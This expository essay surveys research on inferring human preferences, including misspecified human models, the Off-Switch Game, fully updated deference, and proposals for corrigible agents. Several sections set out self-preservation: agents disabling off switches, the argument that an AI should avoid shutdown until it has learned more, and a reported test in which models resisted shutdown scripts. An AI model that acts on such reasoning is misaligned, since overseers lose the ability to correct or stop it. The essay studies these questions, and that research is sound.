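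The predictions about revenue and emissions need only a model that predicts behaviour accurately. The claim that people would be better off also depends on which of their choices were mistakes. If buyers give too little attention to future fuel costs, a model that assumes they are rational will treat their neglect as a preference.

*The Specification Trap* accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor from outside. For example, the route model in Google Maps probably matches no driver's preferences exactly, but a slightly wrong route delays a driver by only a few minutes.

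## How far a small error in the human model can mislead the machine

Route planning is an easy case for a slightly wrong human model. Some researchers have studied harder cases by deliberately giving a simulated machine the wrong model and measuring the damage. Others have proved which errors leave the inferred reward function intact. Their conclusions look contradictory, largely because the researchers measure error differently and assume different things about what people might want.

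### Expecting too much or too little of people

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2016, using a navigation task. A person steers the robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. A parameter λ, which works like β, sets how reliably the robot expects the person to choose. They found that regret was lowest when λ was set to an intermediate value.

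The cyclist example shows why very low and very high values of λ both fail. The river path is worth θ − 1 more to her than the main road, so she prefers it whether θ is 2 or 4. With β = 2, she takes the main road about once in 8 rides if θ is 2 and once in 400 if θ is 4, so an observer can eventually tell the two values apart. The observer could not do so if β were 0, because she would take each route half the time whichever value was right, or if β were infinite, because she would always take the river path. Knowing θ would matter if a diversion lengthened the river path to 35 minutes, because she would still want to take it if θ were 4 but not if it were 2.

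The experiment is weaker evidence about wrong models than it looks, because the simulated person chose a path suited to teaching a robot with that particular λ, so there was no true λ for the robot to get wrong. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) varied the behaviour itself, in randomly generated games with three players and 343 states. Both very random and fully deterministic behaviour were hard to interpret, and one of its methods worked consistently when β was between 0.05 and 0.5. The results depended much more on the prior over the players' rewards than on the prior over their reliability, which made little difference. When the prior over rewards was nearly uniform, the estimates were no better than guesses.

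### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate ask when a difference between an algorithm's human model f and the real one, g, does no harm. Given unlimited data about a person whose reward function is R*, the algorithm settles on some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if R′ is always equivalent to R*. In symbols, for every pair of reward functions:

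f(R₁) = g(R₂) ⟹ R₁ ≡ R₂

The full definition also requires that f lead to an equivalent reward function when it is correct, that g never produce behaviour that f rules out, and that f and g differ. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires two reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

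| Assumed model | Errors that keep the best policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann model's condition for the weaker standard is that, in every state s,

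argmaxₐ π(a | s) = argmaxₐ Q*(s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking it and acting optimally afterwards. The optimality model has no such tolerance for error, because it determines the best policies directly from the set of actions a person takes. Any departure from the model therefore gives the wrong answer for some reward function.

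Suppose a commuter has three routes, worth 3, 2 and 0 to her. She takes the best on 60% of days, the middle one on 10% and the worst on 30%, out of habit. An observer with a Boltzmann model correctly infers which route is best but ranks the worst above the middle one. This error does no harm while the best route is open. If that route closes, an app that relies on the ranking sends her on the worst route instead of the middle one, and she loses 2 units a day. The canteen customer fails even the weaker standard, because she usually takes the food she doesn't want.

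A wrong β is harmless if the learner can rescale the reward function to compensate, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on β multiplied by value. If a person's β is 1 and the model assumes 2, the inferred rewards are half their true size, and every comparison between policies comes out the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to new environments, where the learned reward function does about as well as the person herself. The cyclist's app can't rescale the reward function, because it fixes the penalty for time and can adjust only θ. If it assumed that β was 0.5 when it was really 2, it would infer from her rides that θ was 5 instead of 2. It would then send her along the 35-minute diversion, leaving her one unit worse off per ride.

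The result also assumes unlimited data. A cyclist with a β of 0.1 takes the better route on only 52% of rides. If she goes by the river 14 times and by the main road 11 times, the correct odds that θ is 2 rather than 0 are about 1.35 to 1. An app that assumes a β of 2 would calculate odds of about 400 to 1. Its best guess would be right in the long run, but until then its odds would be far too extreme.

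### Small errors about time and the environment

None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount factor γ or in the assumed effects of the person's actions. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward function. They later proved that this is not guaranteed.

For example, a woman can go straight home, which is worth 1, or stop on the way. The stop is worth 0 under one reward function, while a second gives her −900 at once and 1,000 one step later. If she discounts with γ = 0.90, the stop is worth −900 + 0.90 × 1,000 = 0 under the second function too, so she goes straight home under both. With γ = 0.91 it would be worth 10, and she would stop under the second function but not the first. If her γ is really 0.90, a machine that assumes 0.91 can't tell from her behaviour which function is right. Larger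 rewards would produce the same result even if the two discount factors were closer together.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures such errors using a distance between reward functions from *STARC* (2023). The distance ignores differences that don't affect how the functions rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 for almost all pairs of reward functions. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true reward function. In the worst case, the inferred function is therefore no closer to the truth than one picked at random.

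They prove the same for errors about the environment and illustrate it with a slippery grid. In a simplified version, a person who steps to the right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each a third of the time. One reward function gives her 1 for each outcome. Another gives her −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so her behaviour doesn't distinguish them. But a robot with a firm grip always lands directly to the right, which earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

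Another theorem covers models, such as the Boltzmann model, in which a small change in the reward function produces only a small change in behaviour. In these models, a tiny error about behaviour can completely reverse the inferred ranking, because people who are almost indifferent behave almost identically whichever option they prefer. A cyclist with a β of 2 who takes the river path on 50.1% of rides prefers it, and one who takes it on 49.9% prefers the main road, but neither would ride even a second longer to get the route she prefers. The STARC distance does not reflect how much is at stake, so mistaking one cyclist for the other is the largest possible error by that measure. The theorem is therefore less alarming than the results about time and the environment, where the stakes can be high.

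Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when the human model is right, so some of this sensitivity does not come from a wrong model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under the standard models, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine acts in the environment where it learned. If the discount factor or the effects of actions change after learning, the reward functions that fit can be as much as 1 apart on the paper's distance measure.

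The counterexamples also require odd preferences. Few people dislike a stop on the way home 900 times as much as they value going straight home. Designers could exclude such reward functions, and Skalse and Abate show that this can help. For instance, if only one kind of event carries reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best, so getting it wrong does no harm. But the true reward function has to be among those that remain, and designers would already need to know a good deal about what the person wants to be sure of that.

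### When reward error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and predicted behaviour, and error in the reward function by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ.

The paper's first theorem shows that, however small the permitted error in the human model, there is a possible person whose observed choices lead to a squared error in θ of more than half the maximum. This holds for any task with a continuous range of actions and any set of observed choices.

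In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if θ is near 0. Her choices fit the Boltzmann model unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, she hugely overrates a tiny interval around one number. If that number is 1 and she picks it, the observer concludes that θ is near 1 when it is near 0.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to affect exactly the choices that the observer happens to see. The example supports this view. The person's bias makes numbers in the interval a billion times as likely relative to the others, but for the divergence to be as low as 0.01, the interval must be so narrow that she still picks a number in it only about once in 2,000 choices. A record made up entirely of such choices would therefore be very unlikely.

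Their second theorem gives a bound on the average error:

E[(inferred θ − true θ)²] ≤ (2 / c) × E[divergence between real and predicted behaviour]

It holds when both the real and the assumed behaviour are strongly log-concave in θ, and c measures how strongly. Roughly, once a rise in θ has made an action less attractive, a further rise can't make it more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The condition can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where moving up is the best choice if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

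The bound can also be very loose. Suppose θ can be anything from 0 to 4, and an app predicts that the cyclist will take the river path on 92% of rides when the true figure is 88%. It will infer θ is 1.82 when it is really 2. The constant c is about 0.004 here, so the theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 2.2. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but that bound can exclude almost nothing. It is 500 with five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98.

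The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head past lava for a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to the future. In both cases, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the error in the human model. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad and the observer must infer where the pad is. The simulated pilots either misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly.

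Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these flights and used it as the true human behaviour. They started with a near-optimal pilot as the assumed model and gradually mixed in more of the imitation policy. As they did, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the reward.

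This is encouraging, but the test was favourable because the observer had only one number to infer and the human model improved by moving in a straight line towards the truth. Real models may improve less evenly, for example by correcting one bias while leaving another that used to cancel it out. The results also don't apply to models that are badly wrong. The divergence in the canteen example is more than 100 times as large as in the cyclist's, so Hong and colleagues' results don't suggest that the assistant should have got the right answer.

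Hong and colleagues' optimism about discount factors doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single value of θ, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including the one that penalizes stopping. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues accept that better measures exist. They chose to measure error in the reward function rather than in the machine's performance because nobody knows in advance where the machine will use the reward function, and some environments would greatly amplify a small error.

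### Misjudging what the person could have chosen

A machine can also be wrong about which options a person had, as with the shopper who noticed only one packet of peanuts. Freedman and colleagues compared several versions of this mistake on 20 × 20 grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her, and the robot inferred how much she cared about avoiding lava and about saving time. Regret measures how much worse this robot did than a robot given the correct set of routes she could have shown, so a negative regret means that the mistaken robot did better.

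| The robot's mistake | Was the best route available to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out routes she had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds routes she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds routes she lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

Reaching the goal was worth 2, so the average regret in the last row is about as large as the value of the goal. But the median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, because the robot still usually chose an equally good route. A few very bad trials produced the high average in the last row, the worst with a regret of 24.7. With only 24 trials of each kind, that average is imprecise.

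The disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot thinks she had. Suppose she can choose only between two long routes through lava and takes the slightly less bad one. If the robot believes she could have taken several shorter and safer routes, it concludes that she likes long journeys and lava.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that some mistakes cancel out on average. This requires that the person would make the same choice from either set of options, and that the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. A designer who always errs in the same direction can't rely on this.

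In another test, the person took "goal" to mean the end of the journey, so she considered only routes that finished there and missed a route that avoided the lava but ended somewhere else. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected that route, and its regret was 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people have many options. That makes the worst kind of mistake less likely, but it doesn't help when someone overlooks the best option, as the peanut shopper did, so designers need to know which options people notice as well as which are available.

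### From a wrong reward function to a bad outcome

A reward function that is accurate almost everywhere can lead to a terrible decision if the machine searches hard enough, although even an inaccurate one can lead to the right decision.

Suppose the true values of a machine's possible plans range from 0 to 1. The machine scores every plan correctly except for one in a million, which is worthless but gets a score of 10. The average error is only 0.00001. The machine will almost never come across a wrongly scored plan if it considers 100 random plans, but if it considers ten million, it has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one, which it will then choose.

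Russell claims that a utility function 0.1% different from the true one would still give people at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. This is very nearly right if the machine's score for every plan is off by at most 0.1% of the full range of values, because the plan it chooses can then be at most 0.2% of that range worse than the best one. But if the error is only 0.1% on average, people might lose all of the possible benefit.

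A small STARC distance does limit the damage, however hard the machine optimises, provided that the environment stays the same:

regret ≤ U × (value of the best policy − value of the worst) × distance

But the constant U can be large. Suppose there are a million plans, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the machine wrongly scores one worthless plan at 10. The distance is less than 0.02, but full optimisation chooses that plan and loses all the available value.

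*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why the true reward often rises during training and then falls. At first, changes to the policy that raise the inferred reward also raise the true one. Eventually the policy reaches the limits of what its environment allows, and it can raise the inferred reward further only by moving along those limits. If the angle between the two reward functions exceeds a critical value, that movement lowers the true reward. The closer the two functions are, the less often this happens.

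Language models have a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model may predict people's existing comparisons well but be unreliable about the unusual outputs that training leads to. The language model may then give repetitive or overlong answers that score highly but that people dislike.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case, in which a single problematic pair of reward functions is enough to invalidate a guarantee. Critics of assistance games can fairly conclude that a nearly correct human model doesn't ensure that the machine will infer a nearly correct reward function. The errors are also realistic, since published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. But the theorems don't show how often inference goes wrong for the preferences people actually have.

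Defenders can point out that in Hong and colleagues' tests, better human models steadily produced better estimates of the reward. Skalse and Abate themselves cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models could cause large errors but that the errors shrank as the models improved. These findings support further work on human models, but they don't show that existing models are good enough. They also don't settle Shah's worry about narrow safety margins, because Hong and colleagues measured the error in θ and not the regret.

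The worst case matters more the harder the machine optimises. An assistant that chooses among a few familiar options will rarely encounter the exceptions on which the theorems rely, so typical results are a reasonable guide to its behaviour. A powerful optimiser searches for the plans that score highest under its reward function, including any whose scores are far too high, so the worst case becomes much more likely.

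Skalse and Abate, like *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend methods that allow for errors in the reward function, for example by penalising plans whose estimated reward is less trustworthy. These methods need a reliable way to tell which estimates to distrust, and the machine's own confidence may not be a reliable guide if its human model is wrong.

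## Whether uncertainty keeps the machine open to correction when its model is wrong

A wrong human model would do much less harm if people could always stop the assistant and correct it. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist being stopped, since it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. Russell and his colleagues argue that an assistant that is unsure about θ has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because a person who reaches for the switch probably knows something the assistant doesn't. But the argument fails if a wrong human model makes the assistant confident when it ought to be unsure, which can happen.

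### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an assistant that has a plan but doesn't know how much the plan is worth to the human. The assistant can carry out the plan at once, for example by disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

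Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability p and −10 otherwise, and she makes the wrong decision with probability ε. The assistant's options are worth:

- Acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting: 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε)

Waiting beats acting exactly when ε is less than 1 − p, and it beats switching off when ε is less than p. The more confident the assistant is in its plan, the less human error it will tolerate:

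| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she errs 5% of the time | Error rate below which waiting beats acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, the assistant does at least as well by waiting for her decision as by acting at once or switching itself off. This holds for any belief about the plan's value, however confident the assistant is. She stops a plan only when stopping it is better for her, and the assistant is also trying to do what is better for her. Lightning that might cut the power gives the assistant no such reason to wait, because it would stop good and bad plans alike.

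An assistant that is certain of the plan's value will wait for a human's decision only if the human never errs. Not waiting is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. But an overconfident assistant would treat a competent adult the same way.

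Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error. Waiting beats acting when the losses she would prevent are larger than the gains she would block by mistake:

(1 − p) × P(she stops a bad plan) × loss > p × P(she stops a good plan) × gain

If a bad plan does 500 units of harm instead of 10, an assistant that is 99% sure of its plan should still wait for a human who errs up to 34% of the time. A small chance of disaster can therefore keep the assistant deferring to the human, but only if it knows how bad the disaster would be.

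Designers can't solve the problem by making the assistant as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, people gained most when the assistant's uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The game takes p as given, but in practice p comes from the assistant's human model. After ten lunches, the canteen assistant put the odds at 163,000 to 1 that its user wanted cake. If a wrong order does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should wait for her approval only if she errs less than about once in 163,000 decisions. Under its Boltzmann model, she chooses the worse option 12% of the time, so it orders the cake without asking. The model correctly allows for human mistakes but misidentifies which choices are mistakes, so allowing for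 them only makes the assistant less likely to defer to her.

### Repeated decisions and costly questions

The Off-Switch Game lasts for one round, and the assistant loses nothing by asking the human. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that changing either assumption can remove the assistant's reason to defer. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the human tells the assistant to switch off in the first, it learns that its proposal was bad, but obeying would give up 99 chances to propose something better, so it does best to drop the proposal and stay on. Letting her reply "wait" as well as "yes" and "switch off" solves this. She can then reject one proposal without ending the game, so an order to switch off means that none of the other proposals is worth having either.

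Questions take up the human's time. If she never errs and the plan is 95% likely to be good, acting is worth 9 and waiting 9.5, so the assistant should act without asking whenever the time a question takes is worth more than half a unit to her. Few people would want a household robot that asked permission before touching each sofa cushion. It could ask about longer plans, but people make more mistakes judging those, which gives the assistant more reason to overrule them. A commenter adds that tiny steps can also be hard to judge, because nobody can tell whether a plan is safe by approving each bit that a computer sends over the internet.

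These failures are often mild. In the post's examples, an assistant that disobeys an order to switch off usually pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the human just rejected. The same commenter argues that the serious danger is a wrong human model rather than human irrationality itself.

### When the assistant considers too few preferences

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) tested how a wrong model affects obedience. At each step, a simulated human orders the assistant to take one of ten actions, and she sometimes errs. The assistant learns about θ from her orders and decides whether to obey. If its model is correct, it does better on average than an assistant that always obeys, except when the human never errs. As it learns more about θ, it obeys less, until it follows her orders only when they are the best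 ones.

The researchers then changed the list of features, the properties of actions that she might care about in the assistant's model. An assistant whose list was missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the assistant more obedient than it was with the correct list, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

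Suppose the cyclist's navigation app considers only time, and she tells it to use the 25-minute river path instead of the 20-minute main road. Its model contains no reason to choose the slower route, so it treats her order as a mistake and sends her down the main road. An app that also considers quiet, shade and bakeries has several possible reasons to obey, and it needs many more rides before it has enough evidence to overrule her. Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

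They also propose a way to check for missing features. The assistant estimates θ as the value that makes the human's orders so far most probable. After a single order, an assistant that relies on this estimate will obey if any θ in its model would make that order the best choice. The assistant therefore obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it been the only order. If it would have disobeyed too many of them, its model is probably missing something the human cares about, and it goes on obeying permanently. With a trial period of ten orders, this assistant did better than an unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

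The check misses orders that the model explains wrongly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a system whose software treats two different actions as the same. The human keeps ordering the good action, and the system predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the check. It then performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the system will never obey an order to shut down.

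### A sign error and a hard-coded switch

Carey's main example is a system that chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of systems, the programmers make a sign error that changes the formula to 2 + 52θ, so the risky action seems worth either 2 or 54. A faulty system therefore always takes the risky action, regardless of what the human orders or how accurately it has learned θ.

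The error does harm only when θ is 1, which happens in 5% of cases. These cases contribute 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average result. The other 95% contribute at most 1.45, so the average is at most −1.05. An off switch that the system is free to ignore doesn't help, because a faulty system calculates that shutting down would lose 54 with no benefit.

Suppose instead that the programmers hard-code the system to shut down when the human tells it to. She can order the safe action and then shut the system down if it starts on the risky one. A sound system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

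This works only if the system can't avoid the situations in which she is able to give the order. If it can reach the risky outcome by another route, a faulty system will take that route, and the loss of 2.5 returns. Carey considers two ways of removing the incentive:

- The programmers could offer a large reward for shutting down. Sound systems would then shut down too, and nobody would get any benefit from them.
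- They could pay the system as much for shutting down as it expected to earn by carrying on. It then has no reason to avoid the switch if doing so costs it anything at all. But if it can gain even slightly by avoiding the switch, perhaps by putting the switch's parts to another use, it will.

Carey chose the numbers to make the point, and a rarer error or a smaller loss could make the average positive. The example still shows why the theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* doesn't protect people from a faulty system. The theorem assumes that the assistant's beliefs about the value of its plan are correct, but the faulty system assigns zero probability to the true reward function. A human model that classified protests as approval could cause the same failure without a sign error.

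Carey recommends a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and has code simple enough for programmers to verify. The system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even when the system's prior and reward function are wrong. This requirement is much less demanding than getting every part of the system right, although nobody had yet shown how to meet it.

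### Avoid shutdown, learn, then optimise

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that starts out very uncertain may still avoid its off switch if it can learn about θ from something other than the human's decision. That decision is the only source of information in their game, but an assistant with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide whether to act. Yudkowsky's article on Arbital develops this into the problem of fully updated deference, in which an assistant that has learned all it can about θ has no further reason to defer.

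In the article's example, an AI thinks that one of three reward functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is correct, and gives each a probability of one third. It begins to pursue U₁, and its programmers move towards the shutdown button. The AI takes this as proof that U₁ is wrong, which leaves even odds between U₂ and U₃. It has six options:

1. Continue to pursue U₁.
2. Switch to U₂.
3. Switch to U₃.
4. Pursue the average of U₂ and U₃.
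5. Shut down and let the humans pursue what they want.
6. Avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as possible, and then optimise whatever reward function the evidence supports.

Astral Codex Ten uses red paperclips for U₂ and yellow staples for U₃, each worthless if the other is correct. The AI gets 50% of the possible value on average if it guesses or makes half of each. Suppose the humans would get 60% without its help. Shutting down is then better than any of the first four options because the humans know what to aim for, even though the AI is far more capable. With a thousand equally likely possibilities instead of two, a guess would get only 0.1% on average, and the case for shutting down would be stronger. But the sixth option gets close to 100% in either case, so an AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

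Arbital explains why designers can't keep an AI open to correction by making it believe that it can never find out which reward function is correct. The AI defers to people only because it expects their behaviour to depend on the correct function, and if their behaviour does depend on it, the AI can learn from watching them. If their behaviour revealed nothing, the AI would have no reason to defer. It would average over the remaining possibilities and pursue the result as a fixed goal. It would also resist any attempt to change the rule by which it learns about rewards, since a new rule would lead it to a different final goal.

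According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the argument from uncertainty requires that the assistant's uncertainty be well calibrated, that people's interventions be a good enough guide to what they want, and that there be no other source of the same information. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that an AI might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

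Russell replies that "keep observing" is itself a plan, so the Off-Switch Game applies to it. Unless the AI already knows what the human would decide, it should propose the plan and wait for an answer. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell doesn't see why anyone would mind. Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning once more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen while it is still uncertain. He says the AI can foresee that point, so it will defend itself in advance.

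Russell's reply works if the AI correctly interprets a refusal. Suppose the programmers refuse because they expect the AI to end up with the wrong goal, however much it observes. The AI can learn this from the refusal only if it has a hypothesis that its method of learning is flawed. If all its hypotheses imply that more evidence will lead it to the right answer, it can only conclude that the programmers are mistaken.

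### Does the example depend on a bad prior?

Ivan Vendrov thinks the example has less to do with deference than it seems. The humans' true reward function isn't U₁, U₂ or U₃, so the AI's prior ruled out the truth. Suppose instead that one of the three is true. An AI that resists shutdown because it expects to do better than the humans may then be right, in which case shutting it down would be a mistake by their own standards. Shah also accepts that an assistant could be right to refuse. If the AI is wrong, it is resisting because of a false belief, and more capable AI systems should have fewer of those.

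Vendrov acknowledges some difficulties with this defence. An AI may never be able to reason in practice with a prior broad enough to include the truth, and developers may select AI systems for their ability to get things done at the expense of accurate beliefs. One commenter objects that greater capability wouldn't correct every false belief about values, because the AI's rule for learning values partly determines what it counts as a mistake. The canteen assistant would reach the same odds on cake if it ran on a faster computer.

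Christiano accepts fully updated deference as a good argument that uncertainty doesn't remove the need to get value learning right. Many researchers want AI that people can correct because they doubt that anyone will solve Christiano's easy goal inference problem, even with unlimited data. They hoped that with a correctable AI they wouldn't need a solution. But if the AI is correctable only because it is uncertain, it will eventually act on whatever it concludes about human values, so they still need one. Vendrov can treat the wrong prior as a separate problem, but it is the problem these researchers were trying to avoid.

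That conclusion concerns an AI that has finished learning. Christiano grants that uncertainty could still be useful if that point is far off. Another commenter on Vendrov's argument suggests letting an AI learn people's preferences and inspecting the result before giving it any power. Vendrov agrees, but would keep some uncertainty in the deployed system because it is unlikely to have learned everything. Christiano also thinks an AI might learn one narrow preference, that people want it to remain under human control, well enough to make fully updated deference a minor problem. It would then defer because it had learned that people want it to, and learning more about them would not remove that reason.

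### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even an assistant with a correct model of a perfectly rational human will sometimes do better by not deferring to her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that writes code to delete some of a user's files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to suit the old version (legacy) or the new one (modern), and only the assistant knows which. Not running it is worth 0, and running it is worth:

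| Her operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (it crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks first. A user with version 1.0 knows that running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The overall average payoff is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is then worth 1 on average, and modern code is worth 2.5 because she blocks it on version 1.0 and gains 5 on version 2.0. The overall average rises to 1.75, the best they can do without communicating. An assistant that maximises her reward will therefore sometimes act without giving her the chance to stop it.

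Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks if she sees only the first digit of her version number. If she sees the whole number, it asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33.

Communication can restore deference if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed. In the original game, it would only need to say "legacy" or "modern". She could then approve the code whenever it suited her computer, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant would lose nothing by always asking. But Garber and colleagues prove that, in some games, letting the assistant say more, but still not everything it has observed, makes it defer less.

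Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs may leave out some of what the user wants, so an assistant that skips a question because doing so gives her a higher payoff may still harm her. If legacy code on version 2.0 actually deletes the wrong files, its true value there could be far below −1, and the assistant has run it without giving her the chance to object. An advanced AI is also likely to know many things that its users don't, so this reason to act without asking could become more common.

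### Ranking deference above usefulness

Designers could also try to build deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty about θ. Benavoli and colleagues treat shutdown as a special case of the assistance game in which the human tells the assistant separately whether she wants it to shut down. They require her preferences about shutdown to be independent of her preferences about the task. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed AI with incomplete preferences, which would be neutral between running for a short time and a long time.

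People can instruct a language model to allow shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them to comply and explaining how.

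Thorstad considers this weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown to continue doing something catastrophic, since the models were only solving maths problems. It also doesn't test the Off-Switch Game, because the models were not designed to maximise a reward function they were unsure about. It does suggest that a clear instruction can make models defer without that design, although some do so more reliably than others.

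Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes building the priority of deference into the assistant's objective. The assistant has five separate objectives, in descending order of importance:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task well.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these objectives, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never compensate for a failure to defer. For example, if the task is worth between −10 and 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the conditions of Nayebi's theorem in the simplest case. The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for not waiting, so acting without approval lowers the sum by 86 points. The assistant could gain at most 85 points from truthfulness, reversibility and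 task performance combined.

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an assistant with these objectives always waits when it can, however often the human errs and whatever each side knows. The assistant therefore avoids the results that Garber and colleagues found. It doesn't need uncertainty about θ or a good human model to defer.

This approach sacrifices some performance. In the file example, an assistant that always waited and couldn't communicate would get a payoff of 1 instead of 1.75. If it could tell the user which type of code it had written, waiting wouldn't reduce the payoff, and its lowest-ranked objective would give it a reason to tell her. But people would still have to read and answer its requests. Thorstad argues that proposed technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and having to wait for approval at every step would be an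 extreme case.

Designers also have to specify or learn the five objectives. Nayebi gives an upper limit on the probability that an assistant with imperfectly learned objectives will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. With the weights above, that limit is about 9% even if the error in the total score is only 0.01 on a scale of almost 200 points. The error has to stay that small in every situation, which is hard to ensure by training on examples. Wider gaps between the weights would improve the guarantee, but larger weights magnify any errors in the objectives they multiply.

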